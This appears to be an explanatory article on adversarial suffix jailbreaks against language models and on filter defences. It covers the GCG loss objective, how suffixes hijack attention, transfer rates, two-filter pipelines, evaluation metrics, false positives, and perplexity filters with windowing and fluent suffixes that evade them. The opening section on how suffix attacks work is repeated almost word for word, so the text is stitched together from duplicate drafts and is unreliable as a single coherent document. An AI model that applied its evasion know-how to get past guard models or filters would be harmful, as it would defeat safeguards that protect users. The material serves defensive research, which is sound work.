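# Guard models and input or output filters as defences against adversarial suffix jailbreaks

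## How suffix attacks work and where a filter can stop them

An adversarial suffix is a string of text that makes a language model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. A search program finds the string, and the attacker pastes it after the request. Since 2023, researchers and AI companies have tried to stop these attacks with filters, which are separate programs that check the user's input, the model's output, or both, and block whatever looks harmful. Some filters are simple statistical checks. Others are guard models, which are language models trained or prompted to classify text as allowed or harmful. Here, "target model" means the model that the filter protects.

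A filter is useful as a defence only if it can catch something the target model's own training misses. This section therefore starts with that training and how a suffix affects it.

### Tokens, refusals and jailbreaks

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so the answer grows a token at a time. The probability of an answer that consists of the tokens a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on is therefore a product:

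p(answer | prompt) = p(a₁ | prompt) × p(a₂ | prompt, a₁) × p(a₃ | prompt, a₁, a₂) × …

Each factor depends on everything before it, which gives the opening words of an answer a lot of influence over the rest.

A model trained only to continue internet text will continue a harmful request about as readily as any other. Developers therefore train it further, with example answers and human ratings, until it declines such requests. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) describes a weakness in this refusal training, which it calls shallow safety alignment. The training changes the model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of the answer, which is enough to produce a basic refusal, and has much less effect on later tokens. If the answer starts with something other than a refusal, the protection quickly fails.

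The reasons training produces this result are fairly well understood. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) points out that people put a refusal at the start of a reply, so the training examples do too. Developers also penalise large departures from the original model, to keep it useful, and changing the first few tokens is a small change that yields a refusal because the later tokens follow from them. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces the problem to this tendency to stay consistent with earlier text. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still described current models as shallowly aligned, though it cited the 2024 finding for this.

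A jailbreak is any prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. People wrote the earliest ones by hand, usually as role-play. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) distinguishes these from attacks in which a second language model writes a prompt and revises it based on the reply, and from attacks that use the target model's internals to search for a suffix.

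### What the search looks for

The suffix attack in its present form comes from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient or GCG, leaves the user's request as it is and adds tokens after it. The search then adjusts those tokens to raise the probability that the answer opens with agreement. Write r for the request, s for the suffix and a for an opening that agrees to the request and restates it. The search tries to make this quantity small:

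loss(s) = −log p(a | r, s)

Nothing in the expression describes the harmful content. Zou and colleagues considered targeting one exact harmful text but decided against it, because a harmful answer can take many forms and a suffix tuned to one text would work for only one request. An agreeing opening is enough if the model then continues to comply, as it often does when its refusal training is shallow. The opening has to restate the request because a suffix could otherwise get the model to start agreeably by changing the subject. This ties the attack to a request that is still in the prompt, which matters for filters.

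GCG needs access to the model's weights (white-box access) because it uses gradients to estimate which token replacements would lower the loss. The resulting suffix is often gibberish, because the loss has no term for grammar or sense and very few of the possible token strings read like language. Zou and colleagues did find one suffix containing something close to an instruction to begin with agreement, but others had no such structure. They guessed that nobody had made this kind of attack work earlier because researchers who attacked text classifiers had to preserve the meaning of the original text, so adding junk would have proved little. An attacker can freely add junk to a chatbot prompt, because no added text ought to make a harmful answer acceptable. Perplexity filters, which look for text unlike ordinary language, depend on that junk to detect the attack.

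*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) gives the most detailed explanation so far of how a nonsense string can override a plain request. Chat software inserts a few fixed tokens between the user's text and the model's answer to mark the change of speaker. The model's attention mechanism, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, gathers the prompt's content into those positions just before the answer begins. Ben-Tov and colleagues made 1,200 suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and combined them with 741 harmful instructions. When they blocked attention from the suffix to the fixed tokens, almost all the previously successful attacks failed. Blocking the suffix's other routes only occasionally had an effect.

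They then measured how much each part of the prompt contributed at the last of those positions. The suffixes contributed over one and a half times as much as other kinds of added text, including a handwritten jailbreak. In a successful attack, the request's own contribution to the computation that starts the answer nearly vanished. Damping the strongest one percent of the attention links from the user's text to the fixed tokens cut attack success from 60% to 9% on Gemma 2, to 16% on a Qwen2.5 model and to 24% on a Llama 3.1 model. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by about two percentage points or less. This is decent evidence that the mechanism causes the jailbreak rather than merely accompanying it. All three models are small, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and it is unclear how far the account extends to the largest ones.

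### Universality and transfer

A suffix is universal to the extent that it works on many different requests. It transfers if it works against a model other than the one used in the search. These properties matter to different attackers, though people often confuse them. A universal suffix saves an attacker from repeating the search for every request, while one that transfers lets an attacker target a model whose weights are secret.

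In 2023, Zou and colleagues searched for a single suffix using 25 harmful requests, then tried it on 100 new ones. It worked on 98% of them with Vicuna-7B and 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, both open models. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that even a suffix developed on one request usually works on some others. Most of their suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions tested, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60%. Suffixes that worked on more instructions also tended to crowd out the request more strongly (a rank correlation of 0.55 in the layer where the link was clearest).

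Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models. To study the model's internal signal of harm, they computed a "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average internal activity on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. The suffixes that transferred were mainly those that pushed the activity hardest against this direction. Whether two requests were similar in meaning hardly mattered. This fits reasonably well with the crowding-out account, since a request that has been crowded out would also stop triggering the signal that leads to refusal.

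The more alarming result in 2023 was that suffixes from open models also worked on commercial ones. Zou and colleagues tested 388 harmful requests and counted a success if any of several suffixes worked. The success rate rose from 1.8% without a suffix to 86.6% on GPT-3.5, from 8.0% to 46.9% on GPT-4, and from 0% to 66.0% on Google's PaLM-2. On Claude 2 it reached only 2.1%. Zou and colleagues warned that the OpenAI figures might overstate how well the attack transfers, because Vicuna, one of the open models, was trained on ChatGPT's answers and was in some sense a copy of it.

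Those numbers describe models that are now long out of date. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr tested newer ones in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). They studied prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads, so their results are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks. They took GCG strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tried them unchanged on seven others. The strings succeeded in 25 to 36% of attempts on the larger Qwen3-32B, under 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and up to 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

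Direct attacks may be getting harder as well. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) had full access to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, but got harmful answers to only 4.0% of a standard set of requests. Their search was fairly small, so a longer one might do better. Still, a suffix copied from a small open model now seems to fail against most leading models even without a filter. A filter that blocks such copies therefore adds little protection, and attacks designed for the target model or the filter itself are a better test of it.

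### The pipeline

A system with filters on both sides of the target model has this form:

Filter(LLM(Filter(P)))

P is the whole prompt, request and suffix together. The inner filter is the input filter, which either blocks P or passes it unchanged to the target model, written LLM. The outer filter is the output filter, which checks the answer before or while the user receives it. Some output filters also read the prompt, and many systems have only one of the two filters. The attack succeeds if the prompt passes the input filter, the answer passes the output filter, and the answer is harmful.

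A single attempt has to meet all of these conditions. A prompt that passes both filters but produces a refusal, or a page of useless text, gains the attacker nothing. The conditions also conflict somewhat, because a more explicit and usable answer gives an output filter more evidence to detect.

The share of attacks that get past both filters depends on how much their misses overlap. If each filter misses 10% of attacks, 1% get past both when the misses are unrelated, but 10% do when both filters miss the same attacks, and the second filter then adds nothing. Such overlap is plausible when one company trains both filters on similar data. Only a test of the whole pipeline can show which figure is closer to the actual rate.

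There are three reasons to expect that a filter might catch what refusal training lets through.

One reason a filter may stop a suffix attack is that the attacker optimised the suffix against another model. The search lowered a loss computed from the target model's weights. The filter has different weights and a different task, judging whether text is harmful, so there is no particular reason to expect a string that pushes the target model towards agreement to push the filter towards "harmless". The poor transfer that Hofer and colleagues measured between model families lends this some support, although none of their targets was a filter. The argument fails if the attacker includes the filter in the search, or if the filter is so closely related to the target model that the suffix affects both. Zou and colleagues anticipated the first problem. They noted that detectors had been a common defence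 against adversarial inputs in computer vision and had "universally failed", because attacking the model and the detector together proved about as easy as attacking the model alone. For text filters, much depends on the attacker's access. An attacker can compute gradients through a filter whose weights are public. Keeping the filter private prevents this, but anyone who uses the system can still observe what it blocks.

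The request itself also stays legible in the prompt. GCG leaves it unchanged, and a universal suffix has to work with whatever request comes before it. The crowding-out that Ben-Tov and colleagues describe happens inside the target model's computation and does not alter the text. Llama Guard and other guard models that judge meaning rely on being able to read the request. They fail when they cannot recognise a prompt's harmful purpose, either because of its wording or because the request looks innocent and is harmful only in context. An early, anecdotal hint of this came in 2023, when Zou and colleagues suspected that an input filter on Claude's chat interface had lowered their success there, and noticed that an altered request seemed to avoid it. They did not measure the effect.

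The last reason is that the attacker wants an answer a person can use, and a classifier can usually interpret text that a person can follow. The gibberish suffix need not appear in the answer, and the attacker can shape the answer only through the target model. I expect this to be the hardest of the three to get around, at least for requests where the harm lies in detailed instructions.

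## How suffix attacks work and where a filter can stop them

An adversarial suffix is a string of text that an attacker adds to the end of a request to make a language model answer when it would otherwise refuse. The attacker uses a search program to find the string. Since 2023, researchers and AI companies have tried to stop these attacks with filters, which are separate programs that check the user's input, the model's output, or both, and block whatever looks harmful. Some filters are simple statistical checks. Others are guard models, which are language models trained or prompted to classify text as allowed or harmful. The model that a filter protects is called the target model.

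A filter is useful only if it catches attacks that the target model's own training fails to stop. This section therefore begins with that training and how a suffix gets around it.

### Tokens, refusals and jailbreaks

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so the answer grows a token at a time. The probability of an answer made up of the tokens a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on is therefore a product:

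p(answer | prompt) = p(a₁ | prompt) × p(a₂ | prompt, a₁) × p(a₃ | prompt, a₁, a₂) × …

Each factor depends on everything before it, which gives the opening words of an answer a lot of influence over the rest.

A model that has only learned to continue internet text has no particular tendency to refuse harmful requests, so developers train it further, with example answers and human ratings, until it does. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) describes a known weakness of this refusal training, which it calls shallow safety alignment. The training changes the model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of the answer, enough to produce a basic refusal, and changes them much less after that. If anything makes the answer start differently, the protection quickly fails.

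Researchers have a fairly good idea why safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) points out that people put a refusal at the start of a reply, so the training examples do too. Developers also penalise large departures from the original model, to keep it useful, and a small change to the first few tokens is enough to get a refusal because the later tokens follow from them. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces the problem to this tendency of later tokens to stay consistent with earlier ones. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still described current models as shallowly aligned, though it cited the 2024 finding for this.

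A jailbreak is any prompt that gets a model to comply despite its refusal training. People wrote the earliest ones by hand, often as role-play. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) distinguishes these from two other kinds of attack. In one, a second language model writes a prompt and revises it based on the target's reply. The other uses the target model's internals to search for a suffix.

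### What the search looks for

The suffix attack in its present form comes from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient or GCG, leaves the user's request as it is and adds tokens after it. The search then adjusts those tokens to raise the probability that the answer opens with agreement. Write r for the request, s for the suffix and a for an opening that agrees to the request and restates it. The search tries to make this quantity small:

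loss(s) = −log p(a | r, s)

The expression does not specify the harmful content. Zou and colleagues considered targeting one exact harmful text but decided against it, because a harmful answer can take many forms and a suffix tuned to one text would work for only one request. An agreeing opening is enough if the model then continues to comply, as models with shallow refusal training often do. The opening restates the request because a suffix could otherwise get an agreeable first word by changing the subject. This matters for filters because it ties the attack to a request that is still in the prompt.

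GCG needs access to the model's weights (white-box access) because it uses gradients to estimate which token replacements would lower the loss. The resulting suffix is often gibberish, since the loss has no term for grammar or sense and very few of the possible token strings read like language. Zou and colleagues found one suffix containing something close to an instruction to begin with agreement, and others with much less structure. They guessed that earlier attempts had gone badly because researchers attacking text classifiers had to preserve the meaning of the original text, and adding gibberish would have proved little. Someone attacking a chatbot can add gibberish freely, because no added text ought to make a harmful answer acceptable. Perplexity filters depend on the suffix being gibberish, because they look for text unlike ordinary language.

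*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) explains in detail how a nonsense string can override a plain request. Chat software inserts a few fixed tokens between the user's text and the model's answer to mark the change of speaker. Just before the answer begins, the model's attention mechanism, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, gathers the prompt's content into those positions. Ben-Tov and colleagues made 1,200 suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and combined them with 741 harmful instructions. When they blocked attention from the suffix to the fixed tokens, previously successful attacks consistently failed. Blocking the suffix's other routes only occasionally had an effect.

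They then measured how much each part of the prompt contributed at the last of those positions. The suffixes contributed over one and a half times as much as other kinds of added text, including a handwritten jailbreak. In successful attacks, the request's own contribution shrank drastically, so it had little weight in the computation that starts the answer. Damping the strongest one percent of the attention links from the user's text to the fixed tokens cut attack success from 60% to 9% on Gemma 2, to 16% on a Qwen2.5 model and to 24% on a Llama 3.1 model. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by about two percentage points or less. This is decent evidence that the mechanism causes the jailbreak. However, all three models are small, at roughly 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and it is unclear how far the account extends to the largest ones.

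### Universality and transfer

A suffix is universal to the extent that it works on many different requests, so the attacker does not have to repeat the search for each one. It transfers if it works against a model other than the one used in the search, which lets the attacker target models whose weights are secret.

In 2023, Zou and colleagues searched for a single suffix using 25 harmful requests and then tried it on 100 new ones. It worked on 98% of them with Vicuna-7B and 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, both open models. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that even a suffix found using one request usually works on some others. Most of their suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60%. Suffixes that worked on more instructions also tended to dominate the fixed tokens more strongly (the rank correlation was 0.55 in the layer where the link was clearest).

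Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked at the model's internal signal of harm instead. They generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models and computed a "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average internal activity on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. The suffixes that transferred were mainly those that pushed the activity hardest against this direction. Similarity in meaning between requests mattered little. The two accounts fit together reasonably well, because a request with almost no weight at the decisive moment would also fail to trigger the signal that leads to refusal.

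The more alarming result in 2023 was that suffixes from open models also worked on some commercial ones. Zou and colleagues tested them with 388 harmful requests and counted a success if any of several suffixes worked. The share of requests that got a harmful answer rose from 1.8% without a suffix to 86.6% on GPT-3.5, from 8.0% to 46.9% on GPT-4, and from zero to 66.0% on Google's PaLM-2. Claude 2 gave harmful answers to only 2.1%. Zou and colleagues warned that the OpenAI figures might overstate how well the attack transfers, because Vicuna, one of the open models, was trained on ChatGPT's answers and was in some sense a copy of it.

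Those models are long out of date. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) covers more recent ones. It studies prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads, so its results are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks. The researchers took GCG strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tried them unchanged on seven other models. The strings succeeded in 25 to 36% of attempts on the larger Qwen3-32B, under 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and up to 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

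Direct attacks may be getting harder as well. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) had full access to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, but got harmful answers to only 4.0% of a standard set of requests. Their search was fairly small, so a more patient attacker might do better. Still, a suffix copied from a small open model now seems to fail most of the time against several leading models, regardless of the filter, so a filter that blocks such suffixes adds little protection there. Attacks designed for the target model or the filter itself are a better test of the filter.

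### The pipeline

A system with filters on both sides of the target model has this form:

Filter(LLM(Filter(P)))

P is the whole prompt (request plus suffix). The inner filter is the input filter, which either blocks P or passes it unchanged to the target model, LLM. The outer filter is the output filter, which checks the answer before or while the user receives it. An output filter may also read the prompt, and a system may have only one of the two filters. The attack succeeds if the prompt passes the input filter, the answer passes the output filter, and the answer is harmful.

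A single attempt has to meet all of these conditions. A prompt that passes both filters but produces a refusal or a useless answer doesn't help the attacker. The conditions also conflict somewhat, because a more explicit and usable answer contains more for an output filter to detect.

The share of attacks that get past two filters depends on how much their misses overlap. Suppose each filter misses 10% of attacks. Multiplying these rates is correct only if the misses are independent, in which case 1% of attacks get past both. If both filters miss the same attacks, which is plausible when one company trains both on similar data, 10% get past and the second filter adds no protection. Only a test of the whole pipeline can show which figure is closer to the actual rate.

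A filter might catch a suffix that gets past refusal training, partly because the attacker optimised the suffix against a different model. The search lowered a loss computed from the target model's weights. The filter has its own weights, and its task is to judge whether text is harmful, so there is no particular reason why a suffix that pushes the target model towards agreement would also push the filter towards a verdict of "harmless". Hofer and colleagues measured poor transfer between model families, which lends this some support, although none of their targets was a filter.

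This advantage disappears if the attacker includes the filter in the search, or if the filter is so closely related to the target model that the suffix affects both. Zou and colleagues warned in 2023 that detectors had been a common defence against adversarial inputs in computer vision and had "universally failed", because attacking the model and the detector together was about as easy as attacking the model alone. With text, much depends on access. An attacker can compute gradients through a filter whose weights are public. If a company keeps its filter private, attackers can't do this, but users can still observe what the system blocks.

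The harmful request also stays readable in the prompt. GCG does not change it, and a universal suffix has to work with whatever request comes before it. The loss of weight that Ben-Tov and colleagues describe happens inside the target model's computation and does not alter the text. Llama Guard and other guard models that judge meaning rely on the request being readable. They fail when they cannot recognise a prompt's harmful purpose, either because of its wording or because the request looks harmless by itself and is harmful only in context. An early hint of this came in 2023, when Zou and colleagues suspected that an input filter on Claude's chat interface had lowered their success there. They noticed that an altered request seemed to avoid the filter, but did not measure how often.

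Finally, a harmful answer must be readable to be useful, and a classifier can usually interpret text that a person can read. The adversarial suffix need not appear in the answer, and the attacker can influence the answer only through the target model. An output filter loses this advantage when the user can understand an answer that the filter can't, or when each answer is harmless alone but the answers are harmful together. The filter can also act too late if the text reaches the user before it has been classified. Constitutional Classifiers address this problem because they can stop an answer midway.

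### Measures and tests

Four rates recur in the research on filters, and they are easy to confuse.

| Measure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Requests for which the attack obtains a harmful answer | All harmful requests in the test |
| Detection rate | Harmful prompts or answers that the filter flags | All harmful prompts or answers |
| Pass rate | Attempts that neither the input nor the output filter flags | All attack attempts |
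| False positive rate | Harmless prompts or exchanges that the filter flags | All harmless prompts or exchanges |

A high pass rate can accompany a low attack success rate, because the target model may refuse an attempt that both filters let through. Likewise, a detection rate includes prompts that would have failed anyway. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) interpret their figures as attack prompts detected, not as harmful answers prevented.

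The measured attack success rate also depends on how success is judged. Tan and colleagues scored the same attack on a very small Qwen model in two ways. The rate was 93.3% when they counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and 62.6% when GPT-4o judged whether the answer was harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that an attack success rate is an estimate of some underlying quantity, and that two rates are comparable only if both are valid estimates of the same quantity. Many comparisons between filters from different papers would not meet that standard.

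Repeated tries also raise an attacker's chance of success. In one of Hofer and colleagues' experiments, a language model wrote the attack text, and single attempts on GPT-5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. Over four separate runs, the attack succeeded at least once on 30% of the test cases.

Tests differ most in whether the attacker responds to the filter. A static test uses attacks made without regard to the filter, often from a fixed collection. In an adaptive test, the attacker adjusts the attack to the filter. Adaptive attacks were already a problem for spam filters in 2004, when John Graham-Cumming showed that one machine-learning spam filter could learn which words to add to an email to get it past another. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* notes that strong results for language-model defences on fixed benchmarks have also collapsed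 once the attacker could adapt.

Failing a static test shows that a filter has a real problem, but passing one shows only that the filter stopped attacks that weren't designed to evade it. Adaptive tests also have limits. An attacker who sees only whether the system blocked a prompt is much weaker than one with white-box access to the filter, and a filter that withstands one attack may still fail against a different attack or a larger budget.

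In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that their test is static. They assume the attacker is unaware of the detector, and they exclude GCG and similar attacks as rarer and resource-intensive. Their data cover ten months of handwritten jailbreaks and ordinary chatbot prompts from 2023. As new jailbreaks appeared, the share of attacks missed by a detector trained on the first month rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months, even though no one was targeting it. Weekly retraining on the detector's own labels brought detection to 99.7% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

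### Why false positives weigh so much

A false positive rate as low as 0.1% matters because harmless prompts vastly outnumber attacks. Suppose 100 of one million exchanges are harmful and a filter catches 95 of them. If its false positive rate is 5%, it also flags about 50,000 of the 999,900 harmless exchanges, so roughly one alarm in 530 is genuine. At a rate of 0.1%, it raises about 1,000 false alarms for the same 95 catches, so about one alarm in twelve is genuine.

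The share of alarms that are genuine also depends on how common attacks are. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defences against impersonation and fraud, considers a case where attacks are ten times as common, at one interaction in a thousand. With 90% detection and a 0.1% false positive rate, 47.4% of the interventions are correct. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Sending a conversation to a second, more careful check does little harm, but refusing a paying customer or suspending an account does more.

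The example generously assumes 95% detection in both cases. Most filters produce a score and flag whatever exceeds a threshold, and raising that threshold cuts false alarms but lets more attacks through. Developers typically set it so that only, say, 5% of a set of harmless prompts score above it. That works as long as real users write similar prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues checked this for several detectors that use the target model's internal signals. For one of them, a threshold set to flag 5% of curated instructions flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the target model. Over a million exchanges, that would mean 116,000 to 272,000 false alarms instead of the expected 50,000.

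## Perplexity filters, which look for text unlike ordinary language

The first filters built for suffix attacks appeared within a few weeks of GCG, in August and September 2023. A language model scores how improbable the text is, and the filter blocks the prompt if the score is too high, without judging whether the prompt is harmful. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) and *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) both tested the idea. The models they attacked are long obsolete, but later filters still use the two studies' methods.

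### The measure

Write p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₜ for the probabilities that a language model gives to the t tokens of a text. Then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(−1/t)

This is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities. Taking logarithms turns it into an ordinary average, which is how programs compute it:

log perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₜ) / t

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about each token was, on average, the same as in a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

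Suppose a request has four fluent tokens with probabilities 0.2, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.4. Their product is 0.01, so the perplexity is 0.01^(−1/4), or about 3.2. Four gibberish tokens, each with a probability of 0.001, would have a perplexity of 1,000. A filter with a threshold between 10 and 900 would separate the two.

But an attacker sends both parts together. The product over all eight tokens is 10⁻¹⁴, and the perplexity is only about 56 because the fluent tokens lower it. If 36 fluent tokens of the same kind come before the four gibberish ones, the perplexity falls to 5.6, which is hardly different from that of ordinary text.

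### Windows and length

To counter dilution, Jain and colleagues used a windowed filter, which splits the text into chunks of ten tokens and flags the prompt if any chunk scores above the threshold. In the example, with chunks of four tokens, the gibberish chunk still scores 1,000 however much fluent text surrounds it.

Fixed chunks leave a smaller version of the problem, because a boundary can fall in the middle of the gibberish. A chunk with two fluent tokens and two gibberish ones scores about 56 again. *LatentBreak* (Mura, Piras and colleagues, 2025) therefore moved the window along one token at a time and kept the highest score. AutoDAN, an attack that wraps the request in long and mostly fluent text, had seemed hard to detect because the fluent part dominated its average perplexity. With the sliding window, its success on the open model Vicuna-13B fell from 89.3% to zero. *Token-Level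 Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* scores each token individually, taking its neighbours into account.

Alon and Kamfonas kept the average over the whole prompt but added the prompt's length as a second feature, because the same score means different things at different lengths. A two-token prompt with one ordinary token (probability 0.32) and one very odd one (0.001) has a perplexity of about 56, the same as the eight-token attack above. A single unusual token can give a short prompt a high score because there is little else to average it with, whereas a long prompt scores high only if many of its tokens are improbable. Suffix attacks are fairly long because they contain a complete request plus a suffix, while many of the harmless prompts with huge perplexities in Alon and Kamfonas's data were very short. A classifier that uses both perplexity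 and length can therefore distinguish them.

### The results from 2023

Jain and colleagues ran GCG against five open models, each with about seven billion parameters, and used each model to compute the perplexity of its own prompts. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues had published with GCG. The filter therefore let all of these requests through when they had no suffix. It was meant to catch the suffix, and left plain harmful requests to the target model's refusal training.

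Without a perplexity filter, the adversarial suffix attack succeeded on 79% of requests with Vicuna and 96% with Guanaco, though on far fewer with two of the other models. The windowed filter flagged every attack on all five models, while the plain filter missed 1% of attacks on one model and none on the rest.

On AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, the plain filter wrongly flagged 6.3% of prompts on average and the windowed filter 8.9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% to 16.2% depending on the model. These errors probably arose partly because the threshold came from a set of short, clean English requests that resemble one another much more than real prompts do. Jain and colleagues thought that dropping one harmless query in ten "would be untenable". They suggested sending suspicious prompts to other defences instead of rejecting them, or using the flags to help identify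 malicious users.

Alon and Kamfonas used a much larger and more varied set of about 175,000 harmless prompts, including questions about passages of text, Python code tasks and human messages to GPT-4. They compared these with 1,407 prompts generated with GCG and 79 handwritten jailbreaks, using GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to calculate perplexity. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, and all were above 200 after they excluded low-scoring prompts that still contained the search's starting text and didn't work as attacks. However, some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks.

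They did not publish a plain false positive rate. Instead they reported the F2 score, which combines the detection rate R with the share of alarms that are genuine, P:

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

The score gives more weight to catching attacks than to avoiding false alarms. With the handwritten jailbreaks excluded, a plain threshold of 400 scored 87.0%, a threshold of 1,000 91.6%, and the classifier with both features 99.1%. The classifier caught none of the 23 handwritten jailbreaks. According to the paper's table, it also missed 4 of the 359 suffix attacks in the test set, although the text attributes every miss to the handwritten jailbreaks.

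These scores allow an estimate of the number of false alarms. The test set held roughly 26,000 harmless prompts, so a score of 99.1% implies fewer than 20 false alarms, a rate below 0.1%. If the plain threshold of 400 caught nearly all the suffix attacks, it would have raised about 250 false alarms, a rate of about 1%.

Alon and Kamfonas's false-positive rate of below 0.1%, far lower than the 6 to 9% that Jain and colleagues found, comes from favourable conditions. They trained and tested the classifier on prompts from the same datasets, and two-thirds of the harmless ones came from a single collection of instructions. The attacks were also alike, with many suffixes for each of only 67 requests. Alon and Kamfonas acknowledged that data reflecting the full range of real conversations would have been better. Both studies found that perplexity detects ordinary GCG suffixes very well and that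 the difficulty is to avoid flagging harmless prompts.

### Why harmless prompts raise false alarms

Perplexity depends on the model that computes it as much as on the text. A model gives low probabilities to text that was rare in its training data, including plenty of legitimate writing. Alon and Kamfonas found high perplexity among short prompts that contained non-English words, mathematics, program code, misspellings or unusual symbols. Variable names in code can be nearly arbitrary, so even a good model can't predict them. A sentence in a language that the model has barely seen gets low probabilities throughout, so measuring perplexity over smaller windows of text doesn't help.

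A single typing error can push a short, harmless sentence over a perplexity filter's threshold. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports a GPT-2 perplexity of 137 for a four-word sentence saying that a film is good. Replacing "good" with "bad" raises the score to 237, even though it reverses the meaning. Misspelling "good" as "goodd" raises it to 1,045, which is above the higher of the two thresholds that Alon and Kamfonas tested. The tokenizer usually splits a misspelt word into fragments that rarely follow one another, and a sentence this short has few other tokens to bring the average down.

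Measuring perplexity over short windows makes false positives more likely. A single typing error has little effect on the average for a long message, but it can dominate the average for a ten-token window. A longer message also contains more windows, and one bad window is enough to flag it. A filter that catches a short suffix in a long prompt will therefore tend to flag short, harmless oddities too, unless the developer raises the threshold.

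Short conversational replies cause a different kind of error. Alon and Kamfonas found that GPT-2 returned no valid perplexity for some one-word messages, such as "continue" or "yes". These make sense only as replies to earlier messages, which are not available to a filter that scores each message separately.

A company can choose its threshold to suit its users. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) note in *Token Highlighter* that adjusting the threshold can hold false positives to around 5%, with little loss of usefulness on AlpacaEval. But with a single threshold for everyone, most false positives fall on programmers, mathematicians and people who write in less common languages, which the overall rate doesn't show.

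### Readable suffixes

The main objection to perplexity filters is that a suffix doesn't have to be gibberish. A search that also rewards fluent text, or a language model trained to write suffixes, can produce strings with ordinary perplexity, which the filter can't detect. Moving the threshold doesn't help once the attacks score in the same range as harmless prompts.

Jain and colleagues replied that requiring readable suffixes may make the attack less successful. Relatively few strings both read like language and make the target model comply, so a search for both may achieve neither. They tested this with an attacker who had full knowledge of the filter and whose search also tried to lower perplexity. As they increased the weight on low perplexity, the attack's success rate fell below that of the same harmful requests with no suffix. At the highest weight before the attack became useless,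 it nearly always passed the plain filter but passed the windowed one only 20% of the time. Their best variant obtained harmful answers in 52% of cases and passed the windowed filter in 32%. They measured these rates separately, so at most 32% of attempts did both, and the share may have been much lower.

The researchers found this surprising because attackers had easily beaten such combined defences in computer vision. They wrote that the weakness of text-search methods might or might not change soon.

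*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) tested defences on the deliberately simple task of stopping a model from producing the word "purple". A perplexity filter perfectly separated ordinary adversarial suffixes from natural prompts, but an attack adapted to the filter produced inputs with much lower perplexity than natural prompts. Getting a model to produce one word is presumably easier than getting a detailed harmful answer, so this result doesn't directly contradict the one from Jain and colleagues. It does show that their failed searches were weak evidence for the filter's strength.

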